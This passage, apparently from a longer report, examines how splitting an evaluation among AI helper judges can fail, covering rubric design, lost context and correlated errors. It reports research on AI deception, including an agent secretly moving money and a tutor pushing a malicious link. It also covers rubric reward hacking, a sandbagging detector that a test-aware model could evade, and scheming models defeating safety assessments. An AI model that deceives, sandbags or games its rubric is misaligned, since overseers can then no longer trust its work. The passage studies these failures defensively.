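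Some evidence suggests that judges disagree more about how much each part of an evaluation should count than about how to score it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail, and separately choose the better answer. They set aside two models whose attribute judgements depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the other 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases selected for disagreement, agreeing 57.6% of the time about the winner and 92.8% about the attributes. Fitting new weights to each dataset's own labels, without changing the attribute judgements, raised the models' average agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%.

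This supports letting helpers score the attributes while the director sets the weights, with two reservations. Agreement averaged 85.9%, but it was only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, where one might have expected it to be highest. And when two models agreed on every one of the 20 or more attributes the team could compare, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. Cao and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of reweighting came from the first 128 to 256 labelled comparisons. One person could label that many, but hardly anyone has 128 pairs of clinic plans to compare.

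### Organic unities and holism

In the ambulance example, the values fail to add up because the two services do partly the same job. Some philosophers think that values can fail to add up even when nothing is duplicated. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere consciousness also has little value, but that awareness of a beautiful object is very good. For Moore, each part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, and the rest of the whole's value belongs to the combination, much like the −6 in the village.

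Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and argues that a part's contribution can change from case to case. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to them. But if you then learn that they stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it from them no longer gives you any reason to return it to them. He calls this holism about reasons. A holist could say that saving 4 million normally supports the clinic plan but would count for nothing if the authority could save it only by cheating its nurses out of their pensions. No fixed weight for savings would then be right in both cases.

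Those who defend additivity usually reply that their opponents have described the parts too loosely. Roger Crisp holds that the ultimate reasons behind our judgements do not vary. On this view, your reason to return a borrowed book is something like the fact that it belongs to the lender, not just that you borrowed it, and that reason is absent if the lender stole it. Fred Feldman similarly restricts the sum of value to states that have value in the most basic way, so that one adds up the right items and counts each only once. Dancy answers that a condition which allows something to be a reason need not be part of that reason. For example, your promise to return the book may count as a reason only if the book wasn't stolen, without that condition being part of the reason.

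The director does not have to settle this dispute, because both views leave her with the same practical problem. Describing the parts more fully can make their values add up to the value of the whole, but each description then has to include much of the plan. A helper that has to value "losing this clinic while the other one stays open" must also consider what happens to the other clinic.

### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

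Combining judgements can also go wrong when several judges assess the same parts. Suppose a plan deserves approval only if it is both effective and fair, and three judges vote as follows.

| | Effective? | Fair? | Approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority views contradict one another. Most judges think the plan is effective, most think it is fair, and most accept that an effective and fair plan deserves approval, yet most think this plan does not deserve it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts with several judges, where the outcome of a case can depend on whether the judges vote on each legal issue or on the final result. Philosophers call the general form of the problem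 the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem if the rule must accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all judges alike, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. When the questions are linked like the three in the table, any such rule will sometimes give an inconsistent or incomplete set of answers.

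A group can resolve this conflict by voting only on the reasons and deriving the verdict from them, which approves this plan, or by voting only on the verdict, which rejects it. Voting on the reasons gives the group a justification it can state, but the group may then approve a plan that most of its members would reject. Anyone who picks the procedure after seeing the votes also picks the result, so the group has to pick the procedure before voting.

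If the three judges are helper models, the director can also avoid the problem by taking their majority view on whether the plan is effective and deciding for herself whether it is fair. The theorem no longer applies, because she settles the two questions in different ways. Her conclusion also always follows from her premises. In this example, the majority judges the plan effective, so the outcome depends on her own view of its fairness.

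### Rubrics for AI judges

Developers of AI models face these problems whenever they use one model to judge the work of another. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task. The judge checks the work against each criterion, and a formula combines the results. Typically the formula is a weighted sum in which each criterion scores 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not, which makes the formula an additive value model.

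Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, identify four common faults in rubrics written by language models. A rubric for the clinic plan could have all of them:

- Missing coverage: no criterion mentions patients without a car.
- Merged dimensions: one criterion requires the plan to be "safe and affordable".
- Reversed preferences: a criterion rewards the plan for being long.
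- Correlated criteria: "short journeys", "low fuel costs" and "most patients within half an hour" count nearly the same thing three times.

In their method, a model first writes criteria after seeing the task and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it is probably too broad to tell good answers apart, so the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model over those from a strong one, and another removes near-duplicates. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected a set number of proposed criteria, 15 in the main experiments. On average, a rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

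In the last step, Shen and colleagues set the weights by estimating how strongly the criteria correlate and reducing the weights of those that move together. Suppose three criteria vary equally, two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. If the third has a weight of 1, each of the other two gets 1/√1.9, or about 0.73. Together the pair counts for 1.45 instead of 2, so the method reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. The weights depend only on how the scores vary, not on how much anyone cares about each criterion.

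With this method GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, improved from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, a test in which a judge has to pick the better of two answers. Much of the gain came from having the model write its rubric after seeing the sample answers, which brought it to 66.8% without any splitting or filtering. When it wrote the rubric without seeing them, it fell to 42.9%, well below its score with no rubric. The result also depended on which model wrote the samples. The 73.3% came from a mixture of samples by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full method reached 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone.

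The weighting accounted for 3.3 points of the improvement over equal weights, but it worked less well elsewhere. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to criteria written by experts. Compared with importance scores assigned by a model, the weighting lowered accuracy by 1.00 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 with another.

A high score on JudgeBench is not evidence that a judge shares anyone's values. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its labels record which answer is correct, not which one people prefer. Shen and colleagues also improved GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences, from 67.1% to 73.7% on a collection of 10,200 comparisons. But a judge can pick the same winners as people for different reasons, and agreement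 with many users does not show how the director would trade minutes for money. Shen and colleagues warn that their filter can fail where values are at stake, because people may prefer the weaker model's answer if it is more cautious or shorter. They recommend switching the filter off or replacing it in such cases.

### Checklists against overall judgements

A judge could also skip the criteria and give one overall (holistic) verdict. The best argument for using a checklist instead is consistency. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the CheckEval method replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions and raised average agreement between evaluators by 0.45 across twelve judge models. The review cautions that raw agreement doesn't make judges trustworthy, since some of it arises by chance.

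Results on accuracy are more mixed. Qian and colleagues compared their own rubric method with direct judging on six sets of comparisons. The rubric method was about 10 points more accurate on one set of difficult conversations (68.20% to 58.11%), but only about 1 point more accurate on JudgeBench (64.29% to 63.14%). Rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone did worse than direct judging on three of the six sets.

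Part of the explanation is what the judge splits. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked models whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all, and counted an incomplete answer as only partly supported. On one dataset of questions with several correct answers, judges that split the answer into claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges that gave an overall verdict. They had no list of what the answer left out, a simple form of context loss. Judges that instead split the reference text and looked for each of its claims in the answer beat the overall verdict by 12 to 21 points. When Zhang relabelled 60 cases by a looser standard, under which a correct but incomplete answer could pass, the order reversed and splitting the reference did worst. The best way to split therefore depended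 on whether the person wanted the verdict to penalise incomplete answers.

A helper that checks every statement in the clinic proposal could find them all true and still miss that the proposal never mentions dialysis. To catch the omission, it would have to start from a list of the services the clinics provide now.

### Who writes the criteria

The content of the checklist makes the largest difference. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult comparisons, each with a rubric written by experts. Seven judge models were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with their own. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and did the calculation. The benchmark has a deliberately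 high share of cases in which a polished answer is the worse one, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* when they used Claude models to judge reports on computer security. With criteria written by a person, the main judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports. With twelve criteria written by a model, it passed 4.2%, mostly because the model had added requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on how to fix each problem. Every flawed report failed under both checklists. Changing the judge model changed the results by only a few points. A director who lets a helper write her checklist is therefore letting it set the standard, even if she reads every answer herself.

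The rule for combining the answers also matters. Asgari and colleagues usually required a report to pass every check, which can fail many good reports even when each check is rarely wrong. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good reports, and the mistakes are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good reports pass. With another rubric written by a model, allowing a single "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. A different test used answers that people had found faithful to their sources. Judges passed 41.2% of these answers when they applied ten checks separately, and 75.0% when they read the same checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict.

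The director should use a strict rule for any requirement that nothing else can make up for, and a weighted sum for things she is willing to trade, such as minutes and money. Judge models do not reliably distinguish the two. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a judge noted that both answers failed an essential requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. If the director considers a backup for urgent patients essential, she should reject any plan that lacks one before anyone adds up scores.

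## How splitting an evaluation loses the context and the question

A director can give helpers sensible questions, get a correct answer to each, and still misjudge the plan. Suppose one helper approves the mobile unit's timetable without knowing that many patients work on farms and can come only in the evening. Another summarises the chapter on travel in one line that leaves out the patients who lose most. And perhaps no helper is asked whether these patients would still get decent care, which is what the director wanted to know. All three are cases of context loss, where splitting the evaluation removes information or purpose that a sub-judgement needed. They need different remedies. Telling the first helper about the farm workers would fix its answer on the timetable, but giving helpers more to read doesn't help if nobody asks the director's question.

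### Judging from fragments

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step of it. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then used quotations from the review to argue for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations meant to rebut the argument.

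Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert divided the claim into subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a single subclaim was, given its quotations. No judge saw the review or the other steps. At least four people judged each step of the arguments Ought analysed, and an argument passed only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

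| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time, so judges who saw only fragments learned something from them. But the reported accuracy overstates how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each depth after seeing the judgements. With different cut-offs, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. The results also don't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

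Even at depth 2, the judges rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought investigated why, using a more lenient cut-off under which the judges still rejected 12 true claims and accepted 9 false ones. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections. In 6 cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film innovative without calling it innovative. No short quotation conveys the effect of those paragraphs, so a judge who sees only a quotation has good reason to find the argument weak.

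Judges accepted false claims for a similar reason. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but that was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. Ought found many arguments in which the claim had a probability above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the full text as well. A judge who saw only the quotation and answered "probably true" was reasoning well. Asking ten more judges would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same quotation.

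In 8 of the 9 cases, judges also failed to notice that evidence was missing. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation shows that something is absent.

Automated fact-checkers face the same difficulty when they split a claim into small facts and check each separately. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries checking each fact again with the whole claim in view, and describes a trade-off in choosing the size of the pieces. "It runs on weekdays" is quick to check, but a helper needs to be told that "it" is the mobile unit, and the fact matters only if the clinics also opened on Saturdays. Adding this context makes the piece understandable on its own, but also longer and harder to check. The director can largely avoid the trade-off by giving every helper the whole plan along with its narrow question, which takes more computing time but very little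 of her own. The helpers would still lack the farm workers' hours unless the plan mentions them.

### Summaries of summaries

The clinic plan lowers the average travel time by 1.4 minutes a visit, but 2,000 patients lose 40 minutes. A plan that shortened every journey by 1.4 minutes would lower the average by the same amount, so someone who receives only the average cannot tell the two plans apart, however carefully she thinks. If one helper summarises the transport chapter as "average travel time falls slightly", and another combines ten such lines into a page for the director, the page will omit the 2,000 patients because the second helper never received that information.

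Neither helper has written anything false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the claim supports. A reader who learns that average travel time falls may well infer that hardly anyone is worse off. The survey found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim into parts will preserve its truth. It adds that even a split that preserved the truth might not preserve what the claim implies to a reader.

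Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise novels in stages. A passage from late in a book often makes little sense alone, so they gave the model its earlier summaries along with each new passage. The finished summaries still often left out important details or missed the broader context, and they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books.

The model's summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* illustrate this. A version trained only to imitate human summaries wrote one that introduces a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, without ever explaining who she is. A version trained further on human preferences wrote a more coherent summary, but it begins with Obama's election victory in 2008 and omits his childhood, marriage and years in the Senate, all of which the best human summary covers.

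Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this procedure for novels. Without it, though, each piece of training data would have been more than 50 times as expensive. The lower-level summaries also let a reader trace a statement back to its source passage. This is a good way to check what a summary includes, but it doesn't show what is missing. To find that out, the director has to ask for specific information, such as the largest loss that any group of patients would suffer and the size of that group.

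### Losing the original question

The clearest example of a split that loses the question is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and put them to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 paid non-experts. They left out one source that was too easy for the model. On the 952 test questions from the other eight, the model answered 68.9% correctly, and the non-experts' majority answer was correct on 49.9%.

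Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident. The final test had 122 questions. In "subtask delegation", GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them, and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. A person had to answer any subtask that scored below 0.8 and could override the model on the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one. On average it made about nine subtasks per question and sent 20% of them to people. In "top-2 assistance", the model showed people its two most likely answers to the whole question, with a short explanation of each.

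The table gives the share of correct answers, using the majority answer wherever several people answered the same question.

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | Subtask delegation | Top-2 assistance | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0% |
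| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1% | 0% | 100% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| **All** | **122** | **35.2%** | **29.5%** | **38.5%** | **37.7%** |

Delegation scored higher than people alone by 10 points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions), but 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond (five questions). The paper's introduction reports a gain of zero points on the three deception datasets, but the detailed results show an accuracy of zero. Delegation misjudged all 17 conversations in these datasets, while people alone judged 9 correctly and the model alone judged 14 correctly.

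Delegation worked best on FACTS Search, where a typical question involved several facts that people could look up independently. One example is which politician joined a certain council in the year of two other events. People answered nearly half of the subtasks there. On QuALITY they answered only 0.5%, and the result equalled the model's own score, so human judgement contributed almost nothing.

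In the deception datasets, the question was always whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues read the subtasks and found that the model had split up the topic of the conversation instead of that question. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and checking payments. It answered all 14 confidently and sent none to a person. In a third, the model produced subtasks that checked the false claim the assistant was promoting, but none that directly checked whether the assistant was being deceptive.

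Guessing yes or no would probably have got some of the 17 right, so a score of zero suggests that many of the final answers did not address the question at all. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain this, since the same model did well when it judged whole conversations. The rule for involving people could not help either, because it sent them the subtasks on which the model had low confidence, and there was no confidence score for a question that had never been written.

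The failure on GPQA Diamond seems to have been different. Most of its questions required people to satisfy several scientific constraints at once, and these participants lacked the expertise. Sometimes the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9 and the final answer was still wrong. On some logic puzzles in BIG-Bench, it translated each statement into formal logic but created no subtask for solving the puzzle.

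Top-2 assistance kept the question whole and did better overall. Individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But they gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried routing, which means choosing between the human's and the model's answer to each question, in this case based on how confident each was. Routing got 69.3% of the 952 test questions right, only 0.4 points more than the model alone, and the study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. Picking the right answer whenever either the human or the model had it would have reached 77.8%. People were right and the model wrong on 85 questions, but routing sent only 9 of these to people. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence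 was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Most of the differences in the table are weak evidence because each dataset has so few questions. The result on deception is more convincing because the failure is visible in the subtasks, but it comes from one model and one way of asking for subtasks, and better instructions might prevent the failure. Xu and colleagues suggest requiring subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, such as whether it fits the assistant's stated goal, and always including the step that determines the answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) later had a model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it.

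An evaluation of the clinic plan could fail in the same way. Suppose a company that sells mobile units helped write the plan, and the director wants to know whether she can trust it. A helper might break this down into questions about fuel costs, parking and medical equipment, because the plan covers those topics. Every answer could be correct and reassuring even if nobody had checked whether the company left out a cheaper alternative.

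### Covering everything that matters

A missing question can do even more damage when a model trains on the verdicts. Leike and colleagues warn that if a decomposition neglects one aspect of the work, the model may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable direction.

Suppose a model learns to write clinic plans, and helpers score its plans on cost, travel and treatments but not on how often the mobile unit breaks down. Let a plan's real worth be s + u, where s is what the helpers score and u is the value of reliability. A cheaper maintenance contract raises s by 1 and lowers u by 10, making the plan worse by 9. The model still learns to choose the cheaper contract, because only s affects its reward, and it would do so even if u fell by 100. A human planner who had never seen the scoring scheme might have budgeted for maintenance out of habit, in which case the gap in the scheme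 would have done no harm. The director creates a milder version of the same pressure if she picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans.

Language models trained on rubrics behave this way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its earlier version when strong AI judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. The paper explains that a model can satisfy the listed criteria while unlisted qualities, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness, get worse. Checking the listed criteria more strictly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

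Leike and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a remedy in which one model suggests a decomposition and another names aspects that it omits. The second model needs to know the original question. In the gardening example, it would then only have to notice that none of the ten subtasks was about suspicious behaviour. If it had the subtasks alone, it might well have suggested an eleventh question about gardening.

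That may not be enough for the clinic plan. A critic given a list of current services could notice that no sub-judgement covers dialysis. But the director did not know she cared about the longest journeys until she saw how the plan affected them, so a critic could only have guessed that she did. If the critic is a copy of the model that made the split, it may also overlook the same things.

A critic can also name too many omissions, because there is always another aspect to assess. The model-written checklist that Asgari and colleagues tested failed almost every correct security report for this reason. Somebody has to decide which omissions matter for the purpose of the evaluation. The director can do this fairly quickly, since she can read 20 proposed additions in a few minutes. She would be unwise to let a model add all 20 automatically.

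*RubricArmor* (2026) applies a related idea to training, using an adversarial process to repair a rubric's defects before a model learns from it. Other methods act during training, such as rubric dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody thought of. Leike and colleagues also mention judging a decomposition by its real-world results, which for a closed clinic could take years to appear.

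### Turning a question into a measurement

A helper can also lose the question by replacing it with something it can measure. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce for an AI assistant that answers questions about other AI models. The assistant would turn a question in ordinary language into a program, find data that meet the program's conditions, and let a person run the program to check the result.

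One of Steinhardt's examples is a program that tests whether a model "sandbags", or deliberately performs below its ability. The program has one model write 20 tasks, then gives each task to the model under study twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the technical skill of the answers from 0 to 10. The program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

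Steinhardt argues that training data made in this way can never be "wrong", because running a program shows what it outputs. The data does record the output correctly, but that output may be a poor answer to the question. Suppose the model under study does 8 points worse on 2 of the 20 tasks when it sees the label, and equally well on the other 18. The average drop is 16/20, or 0.8 points, so the program reports no sandbagging. Averaging hides the two tasks, just as it hid the 2,000 patients. A model that recognises tests without a label might also escape detection, by doing badly both with and without it. A person therefore has to check the threshold, the choice of tasks, the judge and the label, even though the program runs perfectly.

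The director could check a criterion without reading any code. Suppose she asks whether patients would keep reasonable access to care, and a helper proposes to test whether average travel time rises. She can look for a plan that passes this test but that she would certainly reject. A plan that shortened the journey by one minute for 19,900 patients and lengthened it by three hours for the other 100 would pass, because it removes 19,900 minutes of travel and adds only 18,000. She then knows she needs a different criterion, or a second one that limits the longest journeys.

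### The dispute over problem factorisation

Problem factorisation is the division of mental work into small, mostly independent parts. In 2021 Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how far natural tasks can be divided this way, and researchers still disagree.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and prominent sceptic, thinks ordinary working life has already shown that people are bad at splitting up problems. If a business owner who knows what the business needs writes a contract with a lawyer who knows the law, Wentworth expects it to be worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in law. He argues that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and have found no general solution.

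He also points to a relay experiment in which people took short turns on mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for the next person. The relays failed to solve most of the puzzles. He repeats one participant's account that people spent their turns catching up and repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in relays, and said they had made no rigorous comparison.

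Another sceptic, with experience of engineering teams, says that dividing the work is so hard because finding the best solution can require understanding several parts of the project. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customer needs something slightly different. Ten people can find such solutions by constantly explaining things to one another, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each cannot.

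Defenders reply that groups plainly achieve things that individuals can't, and that AI models differ from employees. Copies of one model need not compete for promotion. Once somebody has developed an elaborate procedure for working together, every copy can use it, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee. Wentworth accepts this last point, but thinks that if so much depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it. Defenders add that repeated training could approximate an organisation far larger than any that exists. Wentworth answers that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

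Both sides agree that some problems split well, and Wentworth himself mentions production lines and competitive markets as examples. The two sides disagree about whether nearly all problems do. This matters for schemes that would train increasingly capable AI by repeatedly splitting tasks, because a single part that people cannot split properly might ruin the result.

The director can delegate the parts of the evaluation that split well and keep the others whole. Checking whether a budget includes every cost resembles the chains of separate facts where delegation helped in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Deciding whether the remaining services add up to decent care is more like the science questions where delegation failed, because the value of one service can depend on the others.

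The engineer's argument also applies less strongly to helper models than to people. Building shared understanding in a team takes a lot of time because every member has to acquire it, but fifty helpers can each read the whole plan before answering one narrow question about it. However, they won't learn the director's purpose from the plan unless she writes it down for them.

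## How errors in delegated judgements accumulate

Helpers that have read the whole plan and been asked the right questions will still get some answers wrong. The harm this does depends partly on how the director combines the answers and partly on whether the errors tend to occur together. Depending on these factors, helpers that are each right 95% of the time can give her a verdict that is right 63% of the time or nearly always.

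### When every answer has to be right

Suppose the director's verdict will be right only if all nine answers about the budget, roads, equipment and so on are right. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. With 20 answers, it would be about 36%.

Independence is a strong assumption, but even without it, the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 9 × 5% = 45%. All nine answers are therefore right between 55% and 95% of the time. The figure is 55% if no two errors ever coincide and 95% if they always do. Correlated errors, which tend to occur together because the judges share a cause of error, thus make this kind of verdict more reliable.

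*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the same bound for teams of AI agents, where n workers whose output nobody checks fail at most n times as often as one worker. A checker reduces the error rate for each answer before the errors accumulate. If a checker catches 80% of the errors and somebody corrects them, 1% of the answers remain wrong, and all nine are right 91% of the time. This assumes that the checker is equally good on every question. A checker that catches every arithmetic error but no missing costs may have the same average catch rate and still let errors in the budget through.

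In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google (2025) measured the effect of central checking across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. They report that errors in the agents' working multiplied 17.2 times when the agents worked independently, but 4.4 times when a central agent checked their work before combining it. Whether a team did better than a single agent depended on the task. A centrally coordinated team did 80.8% better on financial reasoning, while independent agents did 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrained the next.

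### When asking again helps

The director can also put each question to a helper several times and accept an answer once it leads every other answer by k votes. If the helper is right with probability p, its attempts are independent and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 95% and an answer is accepted once it leads by three votes, each accepted answer is right 99.985% of the time, and all nine are right 99.9% of the time. The director needs about 30 answers instead of nine, which costs her almost nothing.

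Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the strategy and the current position and had to give only the next move. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from flawed reasoning, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting per step.

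Voting works only if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one at every step, not just on average. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that it fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to change places on a line. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones they were wrong more than half the time. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right answer 23% of the time and requiring a ten-vote lead only 2%, so extra votes make the result worse.

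To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé gave up some of the isolation between steps. Where the votes disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead, so that a bad move could show up later as a contradiction. With this change, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, whereas moving strictly one step at a time failed beyond 11. The narrow questions had made voting easy, but they had also removed the context the model needed to notice its mistake.

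Different models struggled with different moves, which suggests asking models from several companies, but this helps only to a limited extent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Comparing two models' answers would therefore reveal a shared failure in 40% of such cases instead of 67%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

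Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training data could explain this, but so could human raters who followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" may be partly the fault of the labels. A second opinion is probably most useful to the director when it uses different evidence. For example, one helper could estimate the mobile unit's fuel bill from its planned routes, and another from the invoices of a district that already runs such a unit.

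### Ten results that share an assumption

The nine answers above each addressed a different question. Correlated errors do the most damage when the director instead has many results that all bear on one question.

Suppose ten helpers each test whether the mobile unit is safe on winter roads. If it is safe, every test will give a favourable result. If it isn't, each test still has a 1/3 chance of giving one. A favourable result is therefore three times as likely if the unit is safe, so it multiplies the odds of safety by 3. If the tests are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A director who began with even odds would end up 99.998% sure that the unit is safe.

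Now suppose all ten tests use the same map of road conditions, and there is a probability of 0.2 that it was compiled in summer. A summer map makes every test favourable, whether or not the unit is safe. The probability that an unsafe unit gets ten favourable results is now 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰, or just over 0.2. Ten favourable results therefore multiply the odds that the unit is safe by only about 5, and the same director should be 83% sure that it is safe.

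| Favourable results | Factor if independent | Factor with the shared map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.0 |

Further tests cannot raise the second factor above 5, because the limit is 1 divided by the probability that the assumption fails. Checking the map is far more useful. If checking its date reduces that probability from 0.2 to 0.02, the ten results she already has multiply the odds by about 50.

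Banks made this kind of mistake before 2008 when they priced bundles of mortgages using correlations estimated from years when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, loans that had looked largely independent failed together.

### The argument against automated safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues think correlated evidence could defeat a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, which is to have AI agents do more and more of the safety research. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that even research agents that are not scheming could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

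The first premise is that splitting up the assessment will still leave some parts that need judgement. For instance, someone may have to judge how far experimental results from a model deliberately trained to misbehave apply to a different model that wasn't. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts would disagree about that question.

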